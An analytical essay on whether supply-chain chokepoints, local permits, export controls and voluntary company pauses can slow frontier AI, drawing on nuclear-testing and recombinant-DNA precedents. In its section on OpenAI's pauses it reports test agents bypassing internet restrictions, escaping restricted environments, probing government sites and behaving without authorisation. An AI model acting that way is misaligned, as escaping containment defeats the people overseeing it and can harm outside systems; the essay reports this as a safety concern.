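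The chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) put ASML's planned output of standard EUV machines at about 65 for 2026, up from 44 in 2025. Output could reach roughly 110 in 2028, but ASML doesn't expect even that to meet demand.

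If ASML stopped selling its chip-printing machines, chipmakers would keep using the ones they own and could upgrade them to process more silicon. A halt in sales would therefore limit the growth of chip production over several years, but it would have little effect on models that developers are training now.

TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, took 72.5 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for China's SMIC, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures include simple chips, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI processor manufacturing. Its most advanced production lines were already full, and rivals could not replace them for years. Chen (2026), in *AI hands foundries pricing power*, also expected a long shortage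 of the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory.

That memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), comes from three companies. In the second quarter, SK Hynix earned about 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, with figures rounded (EconoTimes, *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*, 2026). A customer that lost one supplier would struggle to buy enough from the other two during the memory shortage, which SK Hynix thinks could last through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026).

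Nvidia's processors make up most of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI found that Google held more computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because it designs its own processors. Nvidia could therefore obstruct most American developers but not Google. TSMC could obstruct all of them, because it manufactures both companies' processors.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of what they use, so the owner of a data centre could cut them off within days, but it would have little reason to, since its business is renting out computers. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI.

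A developer that couldn't get new processors could try to rent more existing ones. Epoch AI thinks frontier developers probably control less than half of AI computing power, which gives them room to grow by outbidding other users. It also expects their share to rise a good deal within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how many chips the world produces, and a refusal by TSMC would hurt them sooner.

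Capital is different because investors can cut off funding without coordinating. Ganglani reported that by late October 2026, SK Hynix's shares had lost just over half their value since mid-year, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. If enough investors separately lost confidence, every developer that relied on them would have to spend less, which would slow the frontier without a treaty, a law or any intention to slow it. But Asian technology shares rose the same week after Anthropic filed to go public, so investment was still available. Google can also fund much of its development from its profits.

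Employees could also refuse to cooperate. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within days. They wanted their chief executive to return and were not trying to slow development, but the episode shows how much power staff have when nearly all of them act together. At every frontier company, fewer than one in ten employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", though signing was a much smaller step than walking out.

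### Texas pauses its grid approvals

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told state regulators to stop letting new data centres connect to the grid until they finished an audit. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90 per cent of the requests came from data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed a study to determine how much power the first group of projects could have.

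The audit asks developers about their finances, owners, power and water use, and plans to limit noise. Regulators had earlier sent a survey to 377 data-centre companies and received 28 replies, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

The pause was limited in scope. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that it might not apply to projects in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to those that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid. Cobler's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (2026) reported that the audit would cover at most 300 of the more than 1,800 projects in the queue. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the order "all hat and no cattle", meaning all talk and no action.

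The 474-gigawatt figure also overstates what Texas held up, because a place in the queue is only a request and the grid could not have supplied every request. But the pause was still holding up projects in early October, and lenders did not know how long the audits would take.

Builders were already moving towards the second exemption. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) described a shift to on-site power, much of it from gas, and reported that 59 gas turbines without permits had been powering Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre. A builder with its own turbines doesn't need the grid operator's consent, and the builder of Colossus 2 seems to have started without some of the other permissions it needed.

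### How many data centres have opponents blocked?

Local governments have refused far more projects than Texas has. Estimates of the total differ because some trackers count only cancellations while others also count delays.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between January and March. The research firm Relae counted only cancellations and found 16 between July and September, up from seven a year earlier. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and stopped four more with zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap Pro, another tracker, put the value of cancelled projects at more than $260 billion, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

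| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counted | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | 75 projects blocked or delayed | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | 45 projects blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September | 16 projects cancelled | $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September | Projects cancelled | About $130 billion |
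| Heatmap Pro | January to September | Projects cancelled | At least $260 billion |

Heatmap Pro's $260 billion is the best estimate for the year so far, because it covers nine months and leaves out projects that opponents have only delayed. It is still uncertain, because Relae's figure for the third quarter is half as large and only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment.

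The cancellations equal nearly a third of the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend on data centres and AI in 2026. They probably reduce a year's spending by less than that, because a large data centre takes several years to build and pay for, and a company that fails in one town may build the same thing in another.

According to Heatmap Pro, about half the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were eventually cancelled. If a builder has an even chance at each site and the decisions are independent, trying three sites gives it an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.5³) of succeeding at one or more. Every permit for a given site may be necessary, but the builder needs only one site where it can get them all. The same arithmetic makes it hard for five actors to hold back when any one of them can go ahead.

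The decisions are becoming less independent, though. New York has a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centres, legislators in 14 states proposed moratoria in early 2026, and Maine's failed by a single vote in its House. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found that some governments now adopt restrictions before anyone has proposed a project. Planetizen reported that some leading Democrats in the US House want a national moratorium, which would leave builders with no American site to move to, although they could still look for sites abroad.

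Land use is therefore one part of AI development where dispersed authority already works against going ahead. This is partly because a data centre usually needs permission before it can be built, so a town council can stop one by refusing, whereas Congress would have to pass a law to stop a training run.

But councils refuse data centres mostly because of noise, water and electricity bills, and a company can often deal with these by paying. Meta signed an agreement with the utility Entergy Louisiana for seven gigawatts of power, and Entergy claims Meta's payments will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. A town that feared the AI itself would be much harder to satisfy.

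### The anticommons

The American legal scholar Michael Heller described how something valuable can go unused when too many parties have the right to block its use. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998), he discussed Moscow shops that stood empty in the early 1990s while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. The shops were empty partly because several public bodies held different rights over each one. One could sell it, another could lease it and a third could decide who occupied it. A tenant needed all of them to agree, so any one of them could keep the shop empty.

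Heller called this an anticommons, in which hardly anyone uses a resource because too many people can exclude others from it. The opposite happens in a commons, such as an open fishery, where too many people can use the resource and they take too much.

Frontier development seems to meet the conditions for one. If each of the nine inputs had one supplier, and each supplier independently agreed 90 per cent of the time, a developer would get all nine with probability 0.9⁹, about 39 per cent. With two equally willing suppliers for each input, the developer would fail to get a given input only 1 per cent of the time, and would get all nine with probability 0.99⁹, about 91 per cent. A second supplier therefore removes most of the problem, which is why an input with only one supplier matters so much.

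Suppliers also want to cooperate, because they are paid to. Epoch AI estimates that around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023 to 2025 came from the five largest owners of data centres, so Nvidia would lose a great deal of money by refusing to supply them. Hsiao (2026) reports in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix has therefore given up most of its freedom to withhold that share.

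Payment doesn't remove the anticommons completely. Suppose a data centre is worth between nothing and $12 billion to each company that might build one, with values spread evenly over that range, and that suppliers have no costs. If one supplier controlled every input, it would earn most by charging $6 billion, and half the companies would build. Two suppliers of different inputs would each charge $4 billion, and only a third of the companies would build at the total price of $8 billion. With three suppliers, each would charge $3 billion, and only a quarter would build. The total price rises with the number of suppliers because each sets its own price without counting the sales that the others lose.

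This probably slows AI development a little. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, so its customers were paying about five times what the memory cost to produce and sell. But high prices keep out the buyers who can afford least, such as small AI companies and makers of cheap phones, while the leading developers can usually pay.

The anticommons is weaker still once hardware is installed. Unlike the Moscow tenant, who couldn't open the shop without everyone's consent, a developer with working processors can train its next model on them without further permission from ASML or TSMC. A council that turns down a new data centre also leaves existing ones open.

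### Consent for sale and restraint for free

A supply contract and an agreement to slow down both need more than one party's consent, but they are very different bargains. Suppose a batch of processors costs $2 billion to make and is worth $6 billion to a developer. The manufacturer and the developer both gain at any price in between. They can sign without asking what other developers are doing, and if the processors don't arrive, the developer can refuse to pay.

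Suppose five developers each expect to earn $10 billion from their next model, but each would value the reduction in danger at $12 billion if none of them built one. Each would gain $2 billion if all five stopped. But if four stop and the fifth continues, the four together give up $40 billion and the frontier still advances. Each developer therefore needs to know what the others will do, and none is being paid to wait.

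Someone who valued safety highly could offer to pay all five developers to stop, but would have to offer each at least what it would lose. The last to agree could demand far more, because the other four payments would be worth little without its agreement. ASML and TSMC have some of this power over developers, but most other suppliers don't, because developers can replace them. The buyer has no such alternative when a developer refuses to stop. An agreement to restrain frontier development is therefore closer to Heller's empty shops than the supply chain is.

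Frontier development does need many actors' cooperation, but developers can buy it through separate contracts. The exception is a government that refuses for reasons money can't easily change.

### Chip exports to China

The United States has used its control over chips mainly against China. Chinese companies can't buy ASML's EUV machines or Nvidia's best processors, although both companies still sell them less advanced products. China will account for about 20 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2026.

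The Trump administration relaxed even this refusal in December 2025, when it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a processor one generation behind the Blackwell chips. The conditions included outside review, limits tied to sales in the United States and a 25 per cent fee, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues reported. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China.

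Chinese developers could also get round the controls by renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, which was legal, or by buying smuggled ones. American officials spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company and large Nvidia customer, was smuggling chips. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

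A new rule to limit the renting had taken effect four days earlier. A data centre abroad may now need an American licence even for covered chips it already has, if it starts using them to supply a lot of computing power to a Chinese company (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A supplier normally can't withhold hardware that is already installed, but this rule would let the US government restrict the use of some of it.

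Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December, lawmakers had agreed to put three bills into the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The three bills had not yet become law.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.
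- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. Chip companies had called this untested and perhaps impossible, but Nvidia has since announced that it will make some foreign customers use tracking software.
- The Match Act would have officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then apply American controls to foreign companies such as ASML. Those companies would also need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

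The servicing rule could have an effect much sooner than a ban on sales, because it applies to machines that Chinese factories already use. Negotiators softened the rule from an outright ban.

Changes to the AI Overwatch Act show how much default rules matter. As introduced, the bill gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences by passing a joint resolution, which the President could veto. A sale would have gone ahead unless Congress passed the resolution and overrode any veto. The later version begins with a ban, so supporters of a sale would have to get the law changed or wait for the ban to expire.

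Critics think controls of this kind destroy the advantage they rely on. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), written by a former congressman, compares them with the strict limits Congress put on satellite exports in 1998, to which foreign companies responded by building satellites without American parts. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

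Huawei's growth is evidence that a chokepoint can weaken, but the number of chips shipped is a poor measure of how powerful they are. Several countries could already build satellites in 1998, whereas ASML is still the only company that makes EUV machines. Even under looser controls, China would have good reasons to develop its own chips, since the United States could tighten the controls again at any time.

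### Slowing the frontier or choosing who reaches it

EUV machines and advanced fabrication are the strongest chokepoints, because ASML has no competitor and TSMC has none that could replace it. Memory is a weaker chokepoint as long as three companies make it, and Nvidia is a chokepoint for everyone except developers with their own processors. ASML, TSMC and the memory companies all profit from supplying frontier developers, so a deliberate refusal is much more likely to come from a government. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could each restrict one part of the supply chain. The American government could restrict most of it, through its authority over Nvidia and over the American technology in other countries' products.

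So far it has used that power to decide who reaches the frontier. Senator Jim Banks's Gain AI Act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips, but Congress dropped it from the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it. Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) describes limits on American investment in Chinese AI, which have the same purpose. Those limits did become law in December 2025, and Congress extended them to supercomputing.

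Export controls may slightly speed up frontier development. TSMC's advanced production lines are full, so when Nvidia can't sell a top processor to China, an American developer can buy one more. The controls would help restraint only if the United States used its longer lead to slow down, as Amodei hopes. They could also make the Chinese government less willing to join an agreement.

The refusals that held back American data-centre builders in 2026 came from Texas, New York and dozens of local governments, mostly over electricity, water and noise. They delay future data centres more than the models now in training. A limit on how many advanced processors American developers could buy would affect frontier development much more directly, but none of the three bills in the defence package contains one.

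## Must restraint be renewed while development is done once?

Withholding a chip or a permit restrains a developer only while the withholding continues, but a trained model stays trained. Some people therefore think that time favours development, because a developer needs to reach a capability only once, while anyone holding back must keep deciding to do so. When many bodies share that decision, each of them also has repeated chances to change its mind.

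The argument is strongest for published weights. In July 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman postponed an open-weight model indefinitely to allow more safety tests, according to Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*. The company published the model less than a month later. The delay ended with a single decision, and the release cannot be undone. A theft or leak would be just as permanent. Even a company that withdraws a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, keeps the weights and the knowledge of how to make them, and its rivals know that such a model is possible.

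### Six developers and eight quarters

Suppose six developers agree to hold back, and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so in any quarter of a year. If they decide independently, all six hold back for one quarter with probability 0.95⁶, about 74 per cent. To get through eight quarters, they have to make 48 separate decisions in favour of restraint, and the probability of that is

0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 0.09, or 9 per cent.

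The result changes greatly if the developers influence one another or decide only once, or if somebody monitors them and punishes breaches.

| Assumption | All six hold back for one quarter | All six hold back for eight quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently every quarter, with a 95% chance of holding back | 74% | 9% |
| All six make the same choice, but reconsider it every quarter | 95% | 66% |
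| Each decides independently, but only once | 74% | 74% |
| Monitoring and penalties raise each one's chance to 99% | 94% | 62% |
| Monitoring and penalties raise each one's chance to 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A permanent law or treaty makes restraint roughly a one-time decision. If the six developers are still holding back after the first quarter, they will probably still be holding back two years later, because anyone who wants to go ahead must first get the rule changed.

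Penalties have to be large if breaches are hard to detect. Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion from three months of secret training. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching it, the fine must exceed $4 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If they have only a 10 per cent chance, the fine must exceed $20 billion. Monitoring also reassures developers who would break the agreement only because they suspected that others already had.

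The 9 per cent figure is the chance that nobody breaks the agreement even once. On average, there would be a breach in about two of the eight quarters. If the offender stopped again after each breach and the others kept holding back, the frontier would not advance in the other six quarters, and most of the delay would survive. But if the first breach ended everyone's restraint, the agreement would last only two and a half quarters on average. How the others react to a breach therefore matters more than whether one occurs, unless a single quarter is enough for the offender to build something dangerous.

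The number of developers may not stay at six either. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls about 40-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $2.5 million next year and $62,500 the year after. If six developers became 12, the chance that they would all hold back for one quarter would drop from 74 to 54 per cent. According to Tiền Phong's *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo*, OpenAI's leaders argued in 2023 that because costs were falling and more people were building AI every year, stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

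This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could permanently keep the world's AI below a fixed level of capability. It is a weaker objection to slowing frontier development, where each new model tends to cost more than the last. In the same post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders suggested that the main developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year.

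### Developers have to keep going too

Building frontier AI takes repeated effort. Leads are so short that if a company trained one excellent model and then stopped, its model would soon be ordinary. OpenAI's largest training run at the time, for GPT-6 Astra, used more than 100,000 processors, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI would have to spend heavily again to go further.

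But if every developer ran out of money for a year, the frontier would stay where it was. A lapse in restraint would have a lasting effect, because if every developer held back for a year and one then went ahead, the frontier would advance and would not move back when that developer stopped. Development also doesn't depend on any particular company. If each of six developers had an independent 50 per cent chance of training a better model in a given quarter, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one of them did.

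Abilities sometimes disappear when people stop using them. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that people could in a sense uninvent nuclear weapons, because designers rely on judgement, much of it unwritten, that they learn from colleagues and tests. Britain took almost twice as long as the Manhattan Project to build its first bomb, although British scientists had worked on the American one.

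AI companies have less to lose in this way, because weights and code are easy to copy exactly. But running a training job on 100,000 processors probably takes practical skill, and a halt of several years would scatter the teams that have it. Restraint would then partly sustain itself, because anyone who wanted to resume would first have to rebuild a team.

### The nuclear-test moratorium

Nuclear testing shows that restraint can collapse if it isn't renewed, but can also become a habit. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, while the United States and Britain carried on. President Eisenhower later offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty were due to begin in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and then none of the three tested for almost three years. They had no treaty and no inspectors, although large explosions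 in the atmosphere were hard to hide.

At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing, but promised to give notice before it did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union still held back. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it tested a bomb two days later. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, and atmospheric tests by the following April.

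Three states, each with a 95 per cent chance of holding back in any quarter, would have kept up a moratorium of that length only about 18 per cent of the time, so it lasted rather longer than simple arithmetic would suggest. But it ended for all three, because the Americans would not hold back while the Soviet Union tested.

The moratorium also eroded expertise more on one side than the other. The Soviet Union had prepared its new tests in secret. President Kennedy complained in March 1962 that the United States couldn't keep its best scientists working on experiments that might never take place. Lost expertise can make restraint last longer, but it puts a side that stops in good faith at a disadvantage if the other is secretly preparing.

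In 1963 the three states signed a treaty that permanently banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. After that, a government that did nothing remained bound, and one that wanted to leave had to give three months' notice. But the treaty did little to slow the development of weapons, because it allowed underground tests. The United States carried out more tests after signing than it had before. France and China didn't sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

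The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. Congress imposed a temporary moratorium on American tests, and President Clinton extended it. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has never come into force, partly because the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device between the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the end of 2025.

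This restraint has lasted a long time without a comprehensive treaty in force. A worldwide network of sensors makes secret testing risky, and any government that resumed testing would give its rivals an excuse to do the same. The larger nuclear powers also had less to gain from testing by then. The United States, for example, had carried out more than 1,000 tests and could maintain its weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. AI developers, by contrast, expect their next model to be worth much more than their last.

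### The recombinant-DNA pause

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain recombinant-DNA experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumour viruses. Other recombinant-DNA research could continue. The signatories had no power to enforce the pause, but it held for seven months without any known violation.

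This would have been unlikely if the laboratories had decided independently. If 100 laboratories had each been 95 per cent likely to comply in any quarter, the chance of getting through the first quarter without a violation would have been less than 1 per cent. In practice the scientists knew and watched one another, and a violation could have ruined a career. They also knew that the conference at Asilomar was coming, so they were giving up months of work rather than years.

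The conference replaced the pause with rules that matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants. A scientist who ignored them risked losing funding, so restraint no longer relied on goodwill alone. The NIH relaxed the rules over the following years, as experience suggested that the experiments were less dangerous than feared.

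Dispersed authority added some restraint. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in July 1976. It let them resume in 1977 under conditions stricter than the NIH's.

The race to make human insulin in bacteria continued under the rules, but competition moved to the less restricted method. In 1978 a Harvard team had to use a British military laboratory to get the containment it needed for a natural human gene. The new company Genentech and its partners used chemically made DNA, which faced lighter restrictions, and succeeded first. AI companies are also harder to restrain through funding than university biologists were, because they have no common funder like the NIH.

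### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies have made promises about pausing, but each company can change its own promise. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and committed to holding back increasingly dangerous models until it had safeguards to match. It also promised to define each level of safeguards before it reached the level below.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection without fully defining the fourth. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later said its current policy did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level, but the policy still lacked the detailed warning tests the company had originally promised.

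Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Competition rather than an accident prompted the change, and no outside body had to approve it. A commitment of this kind is weakest in a close race, when the company most needs it, because pausing then would set the company back most.

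In June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. The software engineer who writes the blog Tech Trenches called this a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. OpenAI said it would slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. Its promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are sufficient.

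Dropping the pledge didn't end all restraint at Anthropic. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic held back the model's release rather than its training, but this still suggests that a written promise is a poor guide to whether a company will show restraint.

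### OpenAI's pauses

The companies' largest pauses in the second half of 2026 differed a good deal in scope. Some affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is scored on them. Anthropic instead delayed pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data.

| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
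|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Some smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | Sales of its existing models |
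| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Safety research, security work and product sales |

OpenAI described its two-week summer pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, when the pause seems to have already ended. It said it had paused because of the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier company had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

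The pause was only partial, but it took computing power and halted some engineering projects. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August under stricter controls, while keeping some smaller experiments on hold. It released Astra six days after the restart.

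No outside body had to approve the restart. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's legal structure, pointed out that state attorneys general had obtained commitments from the company about such decisions. OpenAI's non-profit parent also kept control over safety when the company restructured. The attorneys general or the non-profit might therefore demand an explanation afterwards, but that is a much weaker check than requiring their consent beforehand.

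OpenAI stopped work again after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions on 20 September. The company ended the affected training run and decided never to resume training that model, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested its defences.

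ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's test agents found unknown software flaws, escaped from restricted environments and reached the live internet. By OpenAI's account, it used the pause to fix the weaknesses before resuming training on 1 October.

Outsiders learned of the restart only on 23 October. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found other flaws in OpenAI's systems during an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the groups had not verified the patches.

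Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, although Amodei had called ten days earlier for the industry to slow down. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that they were making such decisions without knowing what standards their rivals followed. Monitoring would reduce this uncertainty about rivals' standards.

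OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI was weighing the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had already built the model, so it was giving up sales rather than a capability, and it would have to keep deciding not to release it. Its rivals didn't hold back their flagship models, and by November OpenAI was also releasing a new flagship model.

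*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that, after the September pause began, OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. The company has also begun to make some restraint routine. Altman said in September that OpenAI now prepares a safety case, an argument with evidence that a step is safe enough, before some of the training runs it expects to increase a model's abilities most (Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*). Where that requirement applies, a run has to wait until someone has justified it, so going ahead, rather than holding back, needs a fresh decision. But OpenAI both writes and judges the case, and it can drop the requirement at any time.

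### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision and the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

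Six weeks is close to the length of a typical lead, so Amodei had grounds for calling the delay very substantial. METR had also recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, six weeks in 2026 brought about as much improvement as 12 weeks at the previous year's pace. But starting pretraining six weeks later doesn't necessarily delay the finished model by as much. Anthropic could use the time to prepare better data, or use the spare processors to improve its existing models.

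Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule or would see when pretraining began. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be such a serious deception that somebody inside the company would probably expose it.

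The best evidence that Anthropic did postpone something comes from a sceptical blog, Tech Trenches. It reported that the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. Companies can face legal action over false statements in a prospectus, so the blog's author accepted that the delay was probably real, but this doesn't confirm the exact dates. METR's review ended on 29 October, too early to establish whether Anthropic would wait until January. Amodei says the company has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who could check the start date if Anthropic gives them the access they need and lets them publish their findings.

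Anthropic mostly kept releasing products on schedule. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, but has held back the general release of some newer models. OpenAI responded to the general concern rather than to the delay. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that their company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. Tech Trenches noted that their post contained no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

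Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day to close at $106.45, according to WPXI. The rise is weak evidence that investors rewarded the delay, because the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced funds that track them to buy the shares. Investors who had read the prospectus would also have known about the delay for a month. If investors had rewarded it, companies would find it easier to hold back again. The rise does suggest that they didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster, but it is little evidence of how they would react to one of six months.

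Anthropic has also adopted a restraint that recurs with each model that advances the frontier. After training such a model, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described the wait as an experiment. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which projects qualify.

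Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. With four such models a year, a 14-day wait would keep Anthropic's newest model out of capabilities research for 56 days a year, and a 90-day wait for 360. Researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so even the longer wait would slow development rather than stop it. Anthropic doesn't have to decide again to hold back each time, but it can still shorten or abandon the wait, much as it abandoned its pledge to pause.

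## How many actors must agree to slow the frontier?

Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait on its own, but Amodei wants every frontier developer to accept a longer one. That could mean persuading a handful of companies, two governments or most of the world. In a 1973 article, the economist Thomas Schelling offered a way to count how many must agree. He began with ice-hockey players who went without helmets, although many would have welcomed a rule that made everyone wear one.

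### The smallest coalition worth joining

Schelling studied the prisoner's dilemma in larger groups, where each member still does better by going ahead. He used k for the smallest number of members who would gain by holding back together, even if nobody else joined them.

Suppose each of six developers would lose 10 units of profit by holding back. Each one that holds back also reduces the danger to everyone, which is worth 3 units to each of the six, including itself. If m developers hold back, each of them ends up with 3m − 10 and each of the others with 3m.

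| Developers holding back | Each one that holds back | Each one that goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | – |

A developer does 7 units better by going ahead, whatever the others do. If three developers held back together, they would lose 1 unit each, but if four did, they would gain 2 each, so k is 4. The other two would then gain 12 each without giving anything up.

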